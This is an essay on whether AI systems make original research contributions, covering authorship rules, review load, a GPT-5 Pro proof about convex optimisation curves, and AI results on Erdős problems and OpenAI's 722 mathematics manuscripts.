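The first test matters because developers seldom report their failures. If each paper a system writes has a one in ten chance of acceptance at a selective conference, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, which it can then announce. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* is more informative because it reports failures too. Its developers tried four research ideas with AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper published at Agents4Science. Chance also affects human papers, since committees disagree about many of them, but a student does not have time to write 20 papers in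 the hope that one is accepted.

### Who may sign a paper

Conferences have mostly decided who counts as a researcher without considering who did the work. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) notes that almost all journals and conferences prohibit naming an AI system as an author. The NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, for example, has this ban, and ICML counts people who made a significant contribution to the research as authors.

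These rules work well for the invented student project, because the student can answer for whatever the agent did. They work less well for the paper that ICLR reviewers scored at 6.33. Its developers built the system that did the study, supplied a theme, filtered the output and chose what to submit, but it isn't obvious that any of them made a significant contribution to the study itself. Under such rules, the paper might have had no eligible author. The developers withdrew it partly to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on standards.

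The rules therefore treat a researcher as somebody who can answer for the work. They don't show that academics think machines are incapable of original contributions, so they aren't evidence for the insight view. They also make such contributions harder to count. The organisers of Agents4Science argue that existing norms encourage people to hide or play down what AI did. If they are right, some papers at top venues may already contain ideas that came mainly from a language model, and the author lists would not show it.

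Conference submissions were growing quickly long before AI agents could write papers, and those to NeurIPS jumped between 2014 and 2021. Kirgis and colleagues call the growth exponential and argue that it has worsened the match between papers and reviewers, because conferences assign papers with software and often end up with reviewers who don't know the subject. NeurIPS does not ask reviewers to verify every line of a paper.

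Agents could add many more papers at little cost. In the runs with Claude Opus 4.8, a complete paper cost $1,000 to $1,300 in model time, plus the cost of processors. If the community of agents had submitted its 936 studies to one conference, with three reviewers each, they would have needed about 2,800 reviews. Cowan admits that Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its own staff can read.

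Shah proposes that conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated research. Audits would catch invented data, but they would take more time per paper from reviewers who already have too little. Agents could do some of the checking, as they did for the journal that one of the 35 laboratories started, but people would still have to decide whether a result that passed every check was worth knowing.

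## Whether proofs found by AI count as original insight

Proofs are easier to check than experiments because a reader needs no graphics processors, and a computer can verify a proof line by line if it is written in a suitable language. Academics who equate research with original insight also regard theory highly, because theorists have little routine labour to delegate. If AI could do only routine labour, proofs should have been among the last things it produced. Respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals only around 2045, but AI systems advanced much faster than that in 2025 and 2026.

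### A question about gradient descent

Gradient descent, the basic method for training a model, repeatedly adjusts the model a short way down the slope of the error. Each step is xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ), where f is the error, ∇f is its slope and η is the step size. Theorists understand the method best when f is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and smooth, meaning its slope changes no faster than a fixed rate L. For such functions, a standard textbook result is that the error falls steadily towards its minimum if η is below 2/L.

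In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) asked whether you get a convex curve if you minimize a convex function, plot the error after each step and join the points. You do if no step reduces the error by more than the step before. Otherwise the curve can flatten out and then drop sharply, and somebody watching it may stop the training too early. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the question before, although the field is very old.

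In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they proved that the curve is always convex if η is at most 1/L. They also found a function whose curve isn't convex when η lies between 1.75/L and 2/L. The function is ½t² up to t = 1 and the straight line t − ½ after that, so L is 1. Starting at −1.8 with a step size of 1.9, gradient descent behaves like this:

| Step | Position | Error | Reduction in error |
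|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.80 | 1.62 | |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

The first step overshoots the minimum and lands high on the other side, so it reduces the function's value only a little. The second lands close to the minimum and reduces it more than twice as much. With a step size of 1.5, the reductions would be about 1.22 and 0.30, and the curve would be convex. The range between 1/L and 1.75/L remained open, and the same function could not settle it because its curve is convex for every step size up to 1.75/L.

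On 20 August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI uploaded this first version to GPT-5 Pro, a version of the company's model that reasons for longer, and asked it to improve the condition on the step size. After 17 and a half minutes, the model returned a proof that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1.5/L, and Bubeck checked the proof. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes the whole exchange.

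The proof compares two consecutive reductions in error, D₁ and D₂. The slopes at the start of the two steps are g₁ and g₂, and Δ is g₂ − g₁. Angle brackets stand for the inner product, and double bars for a vector's length.

1. Smoothness and convexity give D₁ ≥ η⟨g₂, g₁⟩ + ‖Δ‖²/(2L).
2. Convexity alone gives D₂ ≤ η‖g₂‖².
3. Subtracting gives D₁ − D₂ ≥ −η⟨g₁, Δ⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δ‖².
4. Another property of smooth convex functions, called cocoercivity, gives −η⟨g₁, Δ⟩ ≥ ‖Δ‖²/L.
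5. Together, D₁ − D₂ ≥ (1.5/L − η)‖Δ‖².

If η is at most 1.5/L, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the second reduction is never larger than the first.

### What was new in the proof

By August, a second version of the paper had proved convexity up to 1.75/L, and the paper's own counterexample shows that this bound can't be improved. GPT-5 Pro's bound was therefore better than anything in the document it had been given but weaker than a result already public. Bubeck checked the record of the model's reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web, and he put the case in a chapter on rediscoveries. A reviewer would have found no original contribution in the bound, though the model's argument differed from the one in the second version.

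One can reasonably call the proof routine. Its inequalities are standard, and Barzilai and Shamir had already used cocoercivity. The model also started with a specific condition to improve, and the counterexample showed how far an improvement could go. Bubeck thought some experts could have found the result in hours and most in a few days. He describes the model's proof as a more canonical variant of the one in the first version, whereas the human proof of the best bound needed a clever weighting of several inequalities to make terms cancel.

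People came up with the paper's question, which was its least routine part, so the case is still consistent with the insight view, but only barely. Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models, given a few hours and only the question, later derived the 1.75/L bound without seeing the first version. Outsiders can't examine those runs. If the claim is right, a machine could find the clever weighting a few months after people did, and only the problem formulation was left to them. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* appeared in 2025 in TMLR, which doesn't require novelty.

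Software may be taking over work of this kind, as it did with deriving gradients by hand. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) built AutoOPT, a system that designs optimisation methods like gradient descent. A numerical search first finds a good method, then language models work out its formula and a proof that it converges, and a proof checker verifies the result. People interpret the result and write it up. One of the two methods they report reduces the squared slope at the best possible rate, in proportion to 1/N⁴ after N steps.

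### Problems that people had failed to solve

Open problems are a harder test because they have no published answer to rediscover. Many of those that AI systems have attempted come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Any such δ refutes the conjecture, however small, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

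OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. In eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a colleague of his credits the model with "ingenious ideas". By the standard of reviewers and thesis examiners, the proof was an original contribution, and a much larger one than most human papers make.

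Whether a proof found by AI counts as original insight depends on how much of the idea was already in print. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts most AI results up to August into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and applications of known techniques to problems where experts had missed them. The second kind can come close to borrowing. OpenAI published ten more results that month, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Terence Tao of UCLA, cited in *FrontierMath Erdős*, sees a spectrum. At one end the model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Most published papers would also fall near that second end.

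Announced successes don't show how often the models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer count. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered both difficult and significant. At minimum, a human solution to each had to be "worthy of a paper in a high-level journal". Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

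| Count | Solved, out of 68 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | 2 | About $20,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, official runs | 0 each | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 | Over $220,000 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | Unknown |

Astra solved one of its five problems in all six attempts and another in all four, but needed several tries for the other three. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems solved none of them. Extra money seems to have helped only on problems the model could already solve. The Lean requirement may also make the scores understate the quality of the mathematics. The unit-distance proof filled 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library didn't yet include a deep theorem the proof relies on.

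The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which includes solutions by both people and machines. Many of these solutions come from the several hundred proofs OpenAI released in October.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so if each family corresponded to one problem, the success rate would be about one in eleven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science about how well fast algorithms can approximate answers to hard problems.

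Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three depended on an argument with a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The low number of withdrawals is a poor guide to the overall error rate until people have read the other manuscripts.

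A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one, that it is new and that it matters. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that its Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused the company of getting access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and a proof checker can't settle the dispute.

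Reactions to the October manuscripts have been mixed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

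The most important detail for the insight view is that the model may have posed some of the questions itself, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Several mathematicians suspected it because some questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the suspicion is right, the model did the part that people did in the gradient descent case, and the argument that machines only carry out other people's ideas fails for those manuscripts.

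### Problems as a stand-in for understanding

Many mathematicians accept that the proofs are impressive but deny that solving problems was ever the purpose of their field. By June 2026 some of them had drawn up a public declaration. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University who helped write it, told The Washington Post (2026) that mathematicians may come to spend more effort on setting directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas are deep. The blog New Savanna (2026) excerpts an interview with Ochigame and two colleagues. One, Dr Martin, says mathematics is "also the cultivation of ideas, understanding, judgment, and human insight", and complains that OpenAI doesn't report its model's failures. The other, Michael Harris of Columbia University, wants to take back control from the AI industry over how the field's values are described.

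This reply assumes that hard problems are worth attempting because people who spend years on one develop new techniques and notice connections to other subjects. A solution used to be good evidence that somebody now understood something new, but a machine can produce one without any of this. Tao argued at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that the field will have to rethink its values, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that proofs must also be checked, explained and understood. In September, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort "to flatten it" before the original project has reached its potential (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions secret.

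The unit-distance result is a partial counterexample. Nine mathematicians understood the proof well enough to write a companion to it, and Sawin extended it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the result has already inspired further work. So a machine's proof can lead to understanding if people have time to digest it. Mathematicians had one 18-page proof to study in May and 722 manuscripts in October.

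### What mathematicians said before 2025

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) writes that theorems and proofs were "always the residue of the work, not its product". Older writings partly support this historical claim against a sceptic's suspicion that mathematicians began to value understanding only when machines started solving their problems.

The best evidence is William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, thought that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and Thurston thought the controversy that followed came less from doubts about the result than from people's wish to understand why it was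 true. He also described proving theorem after theorem about foliations, a topic in geometry, until others left the area because they believed he was clearing it out. He later put more effort into giving people the background they needed to join in. Tao has much the same worry about machines flattening problems.

Mathematicians disagreed about what kinds of work to value long before AI was involved. Paul Halmos argued in *The Heart of Mathematics* (1980) that mathematicians exist mainly to solve problems. Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), described problem-solvers and theory-builders as two groups with different tastes, and defended the problem-solvers, who had lower status. Terence Tao, in *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), listed many kinds of good work, including solving a major problem, building a theory and explaining things well.

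Mathematicians have long valued understanding, but they did not use it to withhold credit for a solution. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a test of advanced mathematical reasoning that consisted of hundreds of difficult problems. If a person had disproved the unit-distance conjecture in 2020, hardly anyone would have asked whether the result was really mathematics, because a person who finds such a proof can normally explain it. Machines have separated solving a problem from understanding the solution, so it is reasonable for mathematicians to say now which of the two they value, but it would be unreasonable to say that the solution had never counted.

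Machine learning academics can't give this reply as easily as mathematicians can, because their conferences ask reviewers what a theorem adds and how significant it is. By those criteria, a correct, new and interesting theorem is a contribution whether a person or an AI proved it. Some mathematicians already credit AI with contributions in their own papers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.
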